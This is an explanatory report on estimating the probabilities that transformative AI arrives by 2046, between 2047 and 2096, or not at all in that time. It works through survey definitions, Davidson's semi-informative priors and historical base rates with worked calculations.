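# How likely is transformative AI within twenty years, in the fifty years after that, or not at all in that time?

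## The three probabilities and what counts as arrival

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Nobody can say with confidence when or whether it will arrive, so people who plan around it work with probabilities. Three probabilities, which add up to one, cover the next seventy years: that it arrives within twenty years, that it arrives in the fifty years after that, and that it does not arrive in those seventy years.

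The split comes from *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a 2015 technical report by Owen Cotton-Barratt from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He asked how people working on AI safety should divide their effort between scenarios in which AI comes "soon" (within two decades) and "later" (in the five or so decades after that). He separated the two because direct research on the technical problems is worth most if AI comes soon, whereas slower work, such as drawing more people into the field, has time to produce results if AI comes decades from now.

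Cotton-Barratt left the third case out of his analysis because he thought present work probably matters less if no AI arrives for seventy years. A forecast must include it because the three probabilities have to add up to one. He called the twenty-year line "somewhat arbitrary". He put it where he thought the strategies might start to differ, and noted that moving it would not change the structure of the argument.

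### Cumulative probability, the median and the yearly chance

Suppose, for illustration, that in every year from 2027 on, transformative AI has a 2% chance of arriving if it has not arrived already. Statisticians call this yearly chance the hazard rate. The chance of arrival in 2027 is 2%. The chance for 2028 is 2% of the remaining 98%, or 1.96%, which brings the running total, called the cumulative probability, to 3.96%. The total climbs by a little less each year and reaches 33% at the end of 2046 and 76% at the end of 2096. The median is the year in which it passes 50%, here 2061.

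So the invented forecast gives a 33% chance of arrival in the soon period, about a 42% chance in the later period and about a 24% chance of no arrival in either. The soon-to-later ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, is 0.78. This is the figure that matters when choosing between the two kinds of work.

Headlines usually carry only the median, and nobody can work back from a median to these numbers. Take two forecasters who both say 2050. One thinks that a known list of problems remains and that working through it will take until about then, a few years either way. The other thinks that today's methods will either get there fairly soon or stall, and that after a stall the wait could be very long. Their curves might look like this:

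| | By end of 2046 | By end of 2050 | By end of 2096 | Soon | Later | No arrival | Soon-to-later ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 20% | 50% | 98% | 20% | 78% | 2% | 0.26 |
| Second forecaster | 45% | 50% | 70% | 45% | 25% | 30% | 1.8 |

The medians agree, but the ratios differ by a factor of seven. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, advises against quoting the median year alone for a related reason: it hides how widely the probability is spread. He recommends that even the shortest summary give two points on the curve.

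The twenty years also need a starting date. Cotton-Barratt's "soon", counted from 2015, ends in 2035. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within the next 20 years, a window that closes in 2036. Both windows have fixed end dates, so less time remains in them each year. A rolling window always covers the twenty years after the forecast is made. If the chance of arrival is 2% each year, the probability of arrival within a rolling window stays at 33%. For the window that opened in 2015, the probability falls to 17% if transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2026, when nine years remain. Someone who said "a third within twenty years" in 2015 and repeats it in 2026 is giving the same probability for an end date eleven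 years later.

Surveys have the same problem. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has polled AI researchers in several rounds since 2016, and Adamczewski points out that some of its questions ask about a set number of years from the date of the round. "Within twenty years" therefore meant by 2036 in the 2016 round and by 2043 in the 2023 round. The periods in this report are fixed. Counted from December 2026, the soon period runs to the end of 2046 and the later period from 2047 to 2096.

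### Cutting a published forecast into three

F(y) is the cumulative probability that transformative AI arrives by the end of year y. For a forecast made now, the probability of arrival within twenty years is F(2046), the probability of arrival in the fifty years after that is F(2096) − F(2046), and the probability of no arrival in either period is 1 − F(2096). Few published forecasts give figures for 2046 and 2096, so we have to interpolate between the years they do give, and linear interpolation is usually good enough.

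An older forecast needs another step, because some of its probability sits in years that have gone by without arrival. The remedy is to take out the elapsed part and scale up what is left:

- soon = (F(2046) − F(2026)) / (1 − F(2026))
- later = (F(2096) − F(2046)) / (1 − F(2026))
- no arrival = (1 − F(2096)) / (1 − F(2026))

A 2020 forecast known as biological anchors can serve as practice in working out the three probabilities. It estimates how much computation transformative AI would need, based on what nature needed to produce intelligence. The research institute Epoch AI lists its results as 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Straight lines between those points give 39% by 2046 and 76% by 2096, and a line from zero in 2020 puts about 5% in the years before 2027. Since transformative AI has not arrived, that 5% is removed and the rest rescaled, which gives roughly 36% for the first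 twenty years, 38% for the next fifty and 26% for no arrival in that time. These probabilities reflect no other information from after 2020, so they leave out much of what is now known.

Some forecasts are conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that experts made in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is, broadly, AI that does virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. The median forecast was an 80% chance that most of the expert panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the experts gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

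Taken alone, the second set gives 41% by 2046 and 97% by 2096. Multiplying both by 0.8 lowers them to 33% and 78%, so the soon period gets 33%, the later period 45% and no arrival 22%. Without this adjustment, the chance of no arrival would be 3%. The adjustment also moves the year of even odds from 2050 to about 2058, but the soon-to-later ratio stays at 0.73 because it scales both periods equally. These figures are rough because each input is a separate median over the panel, and the product of these medians may not match what any one panelist believes.

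Other forecasts depend on a condition but give no probability for it, so readers cannot calculate an unconditional probability from them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, gives dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without pauses or regulation that slows the work. Such a forecast is best read as an upper limit on the probability of arrival within twenty years.

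Published ranges can also end too early to give all three probabilities. Anthony (2020) put the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* to users of the forecasting site Metaculus. In late October 2025 their median was June 2033, and the middle half of the probability lay between October 2028 and June 2045. Three quarters of the probability therefore fell before mid-2045, so the soon period gets somewhat more than 75% and the ratio must be above 3. The range does not show how the remainder divides between the later period and no arrival.

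The far end of a fitted curve may be unreliable. In the AI Impacts survey, each respondent gives three points, and the analysts fit a smooth curve to them and then average the curves. Each curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it generally cannot pass through all three points. Adamczewski shows that one respondent gave 90% at 150 years but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in five thousand. He also finds that better-fitting curves hardly change the survey's averages, so the poor fit mostly affects individual answers.

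### Tests for arrival

Two forecasts that cover the same periods can still be about different events. Karnofsky roughly defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition that AI can meet in any of three ways. It could be able to do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could be able to do the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages. Or it could drive the transition itself, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

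He meant this to be easier to satisfy than AGI. AI might transform the world by outperforming people in a handful of fields, while remaining worse than people at much else.

Most other tests compare AI with people at work, but they differ in which people they use for comparison, how much of the work AI must do and at what price. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, which uses two such tests, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that used the abbreviation HLMI for an easier test.

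| Test | How much of the work | Measured against | Physical work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI, jobs version (Karnofsky) | Tasks behind most full-time jobs or over half of wages | Human employees | Counts | About the same as people |
| HLMI of 2019 (*Forecasting AI Progress*) | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | The median person paid to do the task | Counts | No limit given |
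| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A 90th-percentile professional | Does not count | Up to five times that of people |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Every task | Human workers | Counts | Below that of people |
| FAOL (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation | Human workers | Counts | Below that of people |

As defined, the AI Impacts survey's HLMI is the strictest of these. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so reaching HLMI should also mean reaching FAOL, or very nearly. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI is hard to rank because its definition excludes physical work and allows AI to be expensive, but compares AI with the top tenth of professionals, which HLMI does not clearly do.

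Researchers answer as if FAOL were much harder to achieve than HLMI. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, respondents in the survey's latest round gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of FAOL by 2098. The HLMI date falls within the soon period, but the FAOL date is after the full seventy years.

Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in every earlier round and do not know what causes it. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question follows questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thinking about these may make automation seem harder. Some respondents may also take FAOL to mean that employers have adopted the machines, although both questions are about feasibility. If the gap is mostly a framing effect, anyone who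 quotes only the HLMI forecast is simply choosing the earlier answer. Adamczewski finds that HLMI gets far more coverage than FAOL, and he prefers to pool them.

Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, used a different kind of test. Judges question an AI system and a human from the top 5% who can consult experts, and they try hard to identify the machine. A system might do most paid work and still fail this test because the judges can tell it is a machine.

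Automated AI research is the narrowest test, since it concerns a single occupation, and FAOL cannot come before it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, trace the expectation that AI will outdo every earlier technological revolution to the idea that AI will take over AI research and so speed up its own improvement. If that feedback is strong, the other tests will be met soon afterwards, and it hardly matters which one a forecaster uses. If it is weak, decades could separate automated research from automated surgery, and the choice of test would determine which period a forecaster gives for arrival. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey do not seem to have expected AI research to be automated early. When asked for an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, they most often named one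 in computer and mathematical work.

Another reason transformative AI may not be the easier test is that AI could conceivably reach HLMI first and transform the world some time later. HLMI and FAOL are about what machines could do, while Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI is about what has happened to the world, and economies can take years to absorb a technology.

These thresholds are also all vague. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord illustrates the problem with hikers looking up at a mountain that rises through cloud. From the valley, they can clearly distinguish being inside the cloud from being above it, which helps them decide what to pack. As they climb, the haze thickens gradually, and there is no particular step at which they enter the cloud. Being inside the cloud represents AGI, and being above it represents superintelligence. Both terms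 are useful for planning from a distance but become less useful as we get closer.

Ord thinks the haze has already begun. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press report, describes a small online poll from October 2026 in which 22% of 103 AI researchers said AGI already exists. The poll's definition required only that AI perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person.

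Ord's own threshold in the Forethought essay is higher. It is met by AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose it because people mostly want their plans to pay off before that point, and plans that mature later will probably be disrupted. This is close to Cotton-Barratt's reason for splitting the future into periods, and it makes transformative AI the natural event for the three probabilities. The threshold is imprecise, but the effect on the probabilities is limited. With the invented yearly chance of 2%, a forecaster whose threshold takes five years longer to reach would give the soon period 26% instead of 33%. By comparison, replacing HLMI with FAOL moves the median by 56 years.

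## Base rates from the years and effort already spent

Researchers have been trying to build general-purpose AI since about 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which most people consider the start of the field. By most accounts they have not succeeded. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Davidson asked what probability a forecaster who knew little more than this should give to AGI by a certain date. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet.

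The answer is a prior, a probability to start from before looking at what AI systems can do. Davidson defines AGI in the usual way but adds the condition that it must cost no more than a human would.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the last N days. Using the share of past days with a sunrise as the estimate would give 100% after only three days, which is too few to be certain of a fourth sunrise. The same method fails for a technology that does not exist yet. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that N years without a success would put the chance of success next year at zero and keep it there for ever.

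Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p. At the start, p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each result shifts the odds towards values of p that make that result more likely. After s successes in N trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is (s + 1) / (N + 2). This is the share of successes after adding one extra success and one extra failure to the count.

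If each year of AI research is a trial and all N so far have failed, the chance of success next year is 1 / (N + 2). Davidson set N to 64, which gives 1/66. The chance of failing in each of the next m years is the product (N + 1)/(N + 2) × (N + 2)/(N + 3) × ..., which simplifies to (N + 1) / (N + 1 + m). The chance of success within m years is therefore m / (N + 1 + m). For the 16 years to 2036, that is 16/81, or about 20%.

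Davidson thinks this is too high because the rule starts with a 50% chance that AGI arrives in the first year of research and a 91% chance that it arrives within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never go that fast, as people knew in 1956. Decades of failure lower the estimate but do not remove the initial optimism. Davidson compares the problem to predicting how long a month-old building will stand. Laplace's reasoning suggests about another month, but we know that most buildings last much longer.

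Another fault of the rule is that its answer depends on the length chosen for a trial, even though that choice changes nothing about AI. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

We can remove this dependence on the unit of time by making the trials shorter and shorter. The chance of arrival within m years, after T years without success, then approaches m / (T + m), so there is always an even chance of success in the next T years. Statisticians call this a Pareto distribution, and Davidson notes that it is the continuous limit of Laplace's rule. It still implies that a field one year old has an even chance of success in its second year. For a field as old as AI, the choice between this version and the original hardly matters, since both give 22% for the twenty years from the end of 2026.

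### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept the series of trials and let the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule fixes.

The most important input is the first-trial probability, f, the chance a sensible person would have assigned to success in the first year of research. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2. Davidson's central value is 1/300, and his preferred range runs from 1/1000 to 1/100. He based these on past technologies and mathematical problems that he thought were comparable in some way.

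The number of virtual successes, v, controls how much failures change the estimate. If f is the chance of success on the first trial, the chance on the next trial after N failures is 1 / (1/f + N/v). Take f = 1/100 and a hundred failed years. The yearly chance drops to 1/200 with v = 1, to 1/110 with v = 10, and to 1/1100 with v = 0.1. Davidson thinks the estimate changes too much with v = 0.1 and too little with v = 10. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1.

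The forecaster also chooses the start date from which failures count as evidence and how to define a trial. A trial can be a calendar year or a given increase in research or computing power.

With one virtual success, the same cancellation as before gives a simple formula. After N failures, the chance of success within the next m trials is

m / (1/f − 1 + N + m)

Setting f = 1/2 gives Laplace's 20% by 2036. Setting f = 1/300 gives 16/379, or 4.2%, which is Davidson's figure for calendar years. The Epoch AI explainer lists 4% as the first-trial probability, but that is the resulting chance by 2036, and the first-trial probability is 1/300. With f = 1/300, the formula implies an even chance of success within the first 299 years.

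At this value of f, the start date and the virtual successes have little effect on the estimate for 2036. Halving v from 1 to 0.5 lowers it from 4.2% to 3.6%. Starting the count in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable, raises it to 4.8%. One could argue for a much earlier start, since people have wanted to automate their work for thousands of years. Counting from 5000 BC gives 0.2% if every year has equal weight. If each year is instead weighted by its technological progress, which was slow for most of that time, all the years before 1956 amount to only 139 modern ones, and the estimate is 3.1%.

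### The three periods from the end of 2026

Counting 1956 as the first trial, 71 years will have passed without AGI by the end of 2026. Davidson did not publish figures for the periods that start there, but they follow from his formula with N = 71:

| First-trial probability | Soon (to 2046) | Later (2047–2096) | No arrival | Soon-to-later ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 22% | 28% | 51% | 0.79 |
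| 1/100 | 11% | 19% | 71% | 0.56 |
| 1/300 | 5% | 11% | 84% | 0.48 |
| 1/1000 | 2% | 4% | 94% | 0.43 |

(Some rows miss 100% because of rounding.)

Across Davidson's preferred range for f, the chance of arrival within twenty years varies by a factor of almost six, while the ratio of early to late arrival only moves from 0.43 to 0.56. This helps anyone dividing work between early and late arrival, because the ratio depends only weakly on f, the hardest input to pin down. In this family of rules, the ratio equals 0.4 × (1 + 70/B), where B is 1/f − 1 + N. As f gets smaller, B grows and the ratio falls towards 0.4.

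Whatever formula is used, the ratio of the soon period's probability to the later period's cannot be lower than 0.4 if the yearly chance, meaning the chance that AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, is constant or falling. The probability that AI arrives in a particular year is that yearly chance multiplied by the probability that it has not arrived already, which can only shrink over time. Each year therefore has at most as much probability as the year before. If the probability for 2046 is q, each of the twenty years up to then has at least q, and each of the fifty years after it has at most q. The soon period therefore has at least 20q and the later period at most 50q, so the ratio is at least 20/50, or 0.4.

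The floor on the ratio of the soon probability to the later one is higher for forecasts with a high chance of early arrival, because early arrival leaves less probability for later. If the soon period has probability s, a constant or falling yearly chance gives the later period a probability of at most (1 − s) × (1 − (1 − s)^2.5). The exponent is 2.5 because fifty years is two and a half times twenty. The floor is 0.44 for s = 5%, 0.58 for s = 20% and 1.2 for s = 50%.

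Anyone whose ratio is below the floor must expect the yearly chance of arrival to rise at some point. That can be reasonable, as it is for the invented forecaster who expected researchers to work through a known list of problems by about 2050. That forecaster's ratio was 0.26, and the yearly chance should rise as the list gets shorter. The expert forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, with 33% soon and 45% later, imply a nearly flat yearly chance of about 2.0% before 2047 and 2.2% after.

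### Trials measured in research and computing power

Calendar years take no account of how much work goes on in them. Davidson's alternative is to count a trial each time the total amount of AI research ever done grows by 1%. He justifies this with a standard economic model in which the level of technology, A, grows according to

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

where L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ says whether past progress makes new progress easier or harder, and the evidence from the last century suggests that it is below 1. Solving the equation makes A proportional to a fixed power of R, the total research done so far. Each 1% increase in R then raises A by the same percentage. If every such step in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so does every 1% increase in research.

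To convert his 1/300 into the new unit, Davidson assumed it was right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research effort between 1930 and 2014. AI has grown faster. He used 11%, based on the growth in published papers over the previous twenty years, so one year of AI research counts as about two and a half years in an ordinary field. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 160 trials and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. The formula gives 40 / (299 + 160 + 40), or 8%, Davidson's central estimate with research as the unit. This is about double the calendar-year figure. More trials have failed, which lowers the chance per trial, but the extra trials still to come more than offset this.

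When trials are measured in computing power, each one is a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. To convert between computation and research, Davidson used an OpenAI analysis, which found that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years. He estimated that the stock of AI research roughly doubled in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation.

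At that exchange rate, the growth in computation from 1956 to 2020 equals about 190 years of ordinary research. For the years to 2036, he assumed that computation would become a hundred times cheaper and that spending on the largest system would reach either $100 million or $100 billion. The lower spending figure adds the equivalent of about 37 ordinary years and gives a chance of about 7%, while the higher adds about 69 and gives about 12%. He averaged these chances with higher ones from models based on the computation in brains and in evolution to get 15%.

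Fast growth in these inputs raises the total and also moves probability towards the present, because such growth has to slow down. If the number of AI researchers kept rising by 11% a year, most of humanity would eventually be doing AI research. Davidson therefore assumed 11% growth until 2036 and about 4% afterwards, with spending on computation flat after 2036, so many trials fall before the slowdown and fewer per year come after it.

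With research trials counted from the end of 2026, f = 1/300 and Davidson's growth rates, the soon period gets about 9%, the later period 10% and no arrival 82%, compared with 5%, 11% and 84% for calendar years. The chance of arrival at some point in the seventy years rises only from 16% to 18%, but the ratio of soon to later almost doubles, from 0.48 to 0.90. The split between soon and later therefore depends a good deal on whether one expects growth in research and computing to continue for a decade and then slow. The chance of no arrival depends on it much less.

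### Averaging over rules

Davidson took a weighted average over several definitions of a trial instead of picking one. The weights have to change as evidence comes in. Suppose two definitions start with equal weight, and the chance of no AGI by 2020 was 50% under the first and 25% under the second. Since AGI did not arrive, the first should now have twice the weight of the second.

This correction mostly affects optimistic rules. If a forecaster starts with equal weight on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, the weights become 7%, 36% and 56% by 2020. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights stay equal.

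AGI might be impossible, but none of the rules allows for that, because each implies that enough effort will eventually succeed. Davidson added impossibility as a hypothesis and gave it a 10% probability in his central case. That probability rises with each year of failure, but slowly if early success was thought unlikely. With f = 1/300, 10% in 1956 becomes about 12% by the end of 2026. Most of this method's probability of no arrival therefore comes from AGI being possible but taking more than another seventy years.

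He set the weights by intuition and published three versions:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | 1956 | Mostly 1956 | Mostly 2000 |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on research | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
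| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson regards the low and high versions as quite extreme, because each combines several cautious or several bold choices.

These probabilities start from the end of 2020, so they include years that have now passed. Davidson calculated that ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 would lower the central figure for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. This implies a probability of about 3.6% for those five years, which rises to about 4% if 2026 is included. Epoch AI's summary puts the central curve at about 11% by 2050. Interpolating and rescaling gives roughly 6% for the next twenty years, 10% for the fifty years after that and 84% for no arrival in either period. The ratio of the first period to the second is about 0.66. The update is rough because it keeps Davidson's 2021 forecasts of research and spending, which a serious use of the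 method would replace with what has happened since.

### How much rests on judgement

The choice of f is a matter of judgement, as Davidson repeatedly says. He calls all his arguments for particular values fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction. Epoch AI considers the choice of comparison cases, together with the upward adjustments for research and computing power, the most important part of the framework. The method also risks counting the same evidence twice. Anyone choosing f today knows that AGI did not arrive in the twentieth century, and may pick a low value partly for that reason, then lower the estimate again to account for the same failures.

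Davidson suggested testing the method on other technologies by taking a list of those that people in 1920 expected to be important and checking what it would have predicted for each, but he left this for later work. He doesn't think the same reasoning would make absurd things look likely, such as finding the philosopher's stone, because no serious scientific field is trying to find it, people have been failing for far longer, and there is more reason to think it impossible.

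Once impossibility is among the hypotheses, a forecaster who distrusts f and chooses a high value to avoid ruling anything out can end up with a lower estimated chance of AGI. With a 20% initial weight on impossibility and calendar-year trials, f = 1/50 gives a 7.9% chance of AGI by 2036, while f = 1/10 gives only 5.9%. Someone who starts with f = 1/10 expects early success, so its absence is stronger evidence for impossibility and raises the weight on that hypothesis to 67%. Davidson takes this as a strong reason to keep f below 1/20.

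The single averaged number also doesn't show how little evidence supports it. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both have a 50% chance of heads, but we should be less confident in the second estimate. The range from 1% to 18% conveys some of this uncertainty, but it reflects a range of plausible inputs, and Davidson does not attach a level of confidence to it.

### Research as a series of steps

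Later research builds on earlier work, so AGI was surely less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970, whereas the basic model makes the first year the most likely of all. The yearly chance could also change for reasons outside research, such as a government ban.

Davidson tested how much this matters by assuming that AGI needs several independent breakthroughs, each with its own unknown chance. For a fair comparison, he adjusted f to keep the chance of having all of them within a hundred years at 25%, as in the basic model with f = 1/300. The yearly chance starts near zero and climbs, overtaking the basic model's after 25 to 50 years. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% with one breakthrough to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because requiring more breakthroughs moves probability from the early years, which have passed, to later ones. Counting from the end of 2026, the two-breakthrough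 version gives about 7% for the first twenty years, 14% for the next fifty, and 79% for no AGI in that time. When he required the breakthroughs to come in a fixed order, the effects were similar but somewhat stronger.

These results assume that we have no idea how many breakthroughs are left. Knowing the number could change them a lot. If exactly three independent problems have resisted all efforts since 1956 and Laplace's rule applies to each, the chance of solving all three by 2036 is 0.8%, compared with 20% for one problem. From the end of 2026, the same assumptions give 1% for the soon period, 11% for the later period and 88% for no arrival. The ratio is 0.09, far below the floor, because the chance of finishing the last of the three rises with time.

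This is probably the best way to defend a forecast that AI will come late but not soon. It relies heavily on the problems being independent. Davidson points out that the calculation would give the same result if researchers had already solved 997 of a thousand problems, although most people would take that record as a sign that they would solve the last three too.

In an appendix, Davidson argues that the method does not need the picture of repeated trials. It can be treated as a curve that spreads probability over the total effort AGI might need. He thinks any other reasonable curve with the same initial difficulty, response to failure and forecasts of effort should give an estimate for 2036 within a factor of two of his. As one check, he compared his curve with one that does not decline. The estimate rose from 4.2% to 5.3% with f = 1/300, and from 8.9% to 16% with f = 1/100.

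Davidson concedes that the argument is not conclusive, and the framework clearly fails in one case: it cannot represent confidence in an upper limit on what AGI will require. Take someone who is sure that AGI needs more than 10^20 computing operations and 90% confident that it needs no more than 10^40. The framework would put over half of the probability below 10^23, at the bottom of the range, because its distribution must have a long tail at the top. He recommends that people with such views spread the probability evenly over the powers of ten.

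Davidson's method is less dependable for the chance of no arrival than for the chance of arrival soon, partly because the appendix mainly covers the years to 2036 and the shape of the curve matters more over seventy years. With f = 1/100, using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the chance of arrival within twenty years from 11% to 7% and raises the chance of no arrival within seventy years from 71% to about 80%.

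### The prior in 2026

The method ignores what AI systems can do. Davidson left this out on purpose, so that the result could serve as a starting point. He accepts that a prior is useless when better evidence is available, such as an announcement from Apple of the next iPhone's release date. In 2021 he thought the missing evidence justified a lower probability for the next few years, because AI was not close to matching humans at things like running a company or doing scientific research. AI has improved a lot since, so that reason is weaker now.

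The prior is still useful in 2026 for judging the common argument that AGI will not come soon because people have promised it for seventy years and it has not come. The failures limit how optimistic the prior can be. With calendar-year trials from 1956 and one virtual success, no choice of f up to Laplace's 1/2 gives more than 22% for the next twenty years. But the failures cannot make the chance very small unless it was small to begin with. If the yearly chance starts at 1/300, 71 failures lower it only to 1/371. Davidson concludes that a figure much below 5% for 2036 has to come mainly from a belief, held before anyone tried, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. The last few years have made almost no difference. With f = 1/300, the chance of arrival in the next twenty years was 5.2% after 64 failures and is 5.1% after 71.

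It also shows how strong other evidence must be to justify a more confident forecast. Priors of 5% and 6% for the soon period are odds of roughly 1 to 19 and 1 to 16, while the experts' 33% is odds of 1 to 2. To move from those priors to 33%, a forecaster needs evidence about AI itself that is eight to ten times as probable if AGI arrives by 2046 as it is if AGI does not. To reach 75%, as the Metaculus users did for a somewhat different test, the evidence must be about fifty times as probable. A ratio of eight to ten is not much to require of several years of detailed observations of the technology. A ratio of fifty is a strong claim, and a forecaster who makes it should be able to say which observations would have been so unlikely if AGI were still decades away.

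## Base rates from other technologies and from economic growth

Forecasters have to estimate the first-trial probability in Davidson's formula from the history of other technologies, because the age of AI research doesn't determine it. They can also use that history, and the record of economic growth, to forecast transformative AI without the formula.

### Two transformations in ten thousand years

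On the simplest count, there have been two transformations, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in the roughly 10,000 years since farming began. That gives a chance of about one in 5,000 each year.

This estimate is very weak evidence. Even if the yearly chance had never changed, a count of two would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about a sixth of the estimate to three times it. The counting period also begins with one of the two transformations, so only one has happened since. The worst problem is the assumption that a year in 5000 BC was as likely to bring a transformation as a year today, even though far more people are alive now and technology changes much faster.

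One remedy is to count doublings of world output instead of years. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman's study for Open Philanthropy, puts world output at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC and $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. That is about 15.5 doublings, or one transformation for every 7.7 doublings. The latest doubling took 19 years. At that pace, output would double about once in the next twenty years and 2.6 times in the fifty years after that, and the yearly chance of a transformation would be about 0.7%.

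Davidson weighted past years by technological progress and reached a similar figure, 1 in 130. He treats it as an upper limit for AI, because something other than AI could cause the next transformation.

### How long ambitious projects took

Davidson also lists eleven ambitious scientific and technological projects that succeeded, which took a median of 75 years. After 71 years, work on AGI has not yet taken longer than that. A constant 0.9% chance of success each year would give the same median.

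Mathematics has better data. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, by Asya Bergal and colleagues at AI Impacts, uses a list of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, which the group compiled in 2014 and updated in 2020. It records when each conjecture was proposed and when, if ever, it was resolved. The Kaplan–Meier estimator lets the analysis include unsolved conjectures, so one that has been open for sixty years counts as taking at least sixty years to resolve.

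The share of conjectures still unsolved halves every 117 years, so each has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. The curve is close to an exponential, so a conjecture that has been open for 71 years is about as likely to be solved next year as a new one. This rate gives an 11% chance of transformative AI within twenty years, compared with 8% from Davidson's formula with 1/170 as the first-trial probability.

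Davidson considers conjectures the least informative of his comparisons, despite the better data, because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. The waiting times also date from before mathematicians used AI. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that on 1 August OpenAI announced ten new mathematical advances by its then-unreleased model Astra, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. If AI keeps solving open problems, the 117-year half-life will overstate how long conjectures stay open, and AI could similarly shorten the wait for advances in AI research.

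### The selection problem

A list of successful technologies can be used to estimate how long success took, but not how often attempts succeed. Technologies that never arrived tend to drop out of the record, so a rate based on the remaining ones is too high. Davidson's reviewers suggested a less favorable comparison, with ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. Of these, only flying to the Moon has happened in roughly the form people hoped for.

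Suppose that for each success on Davidson's list there was an equally serious project that could never succeed. AI would then have had an even chance, in 1956, of belonging to either group. About half of the successful projects would have finished within 71 years, so the fact that AGI has not yet arrived lowers the chance that AI belongs with them to 34%. The probability that AGI arrives within twenty years drops from 17% to 6%.

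The conjecture data have a milder form of the problem. Bergal notes that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make conjectures seem to be solved faster than they are. Hard problems may also become more famous, which would have the opposite effect. The last hundred years of the curve rest on few data points, so it is hard to tell which bias is larger.

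Counting the attempts now under way avoids relying on memory. Davidson supposes that scientific fields are trying to build ten technologies as impactful as AGI. If each had a good chance of succeeding every year, several would arrive each decade, and history gives no reason to expect that. If we expect fewer than 0.5 per decade, the first-trial probability must be below about 1/100, and if we expect fewer than 0.25, it must be below about 1/300. Davidson puts little trust in the exact numbers because it is unclear which technologies belong in the ten.

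The table shows how much depends on what a forecaster decides to count.

| What is counted | Yearly chance | Soon | Later | No arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformations per calendar year | 0.02% | 0.4% | 1% | 98.6% |
| Transformations per doubling of world output | 0.7% | 13% | 25% | 62% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 0.6% | 11% | 23% | 66% |
| Technologies that succeeded | 0.9% | 17% | 31% | 52% |
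| Technologies, with one failure per success | 0.3%, then falling | 6% | 11% | 84% |

(The last row misses 100% because of rounding.)

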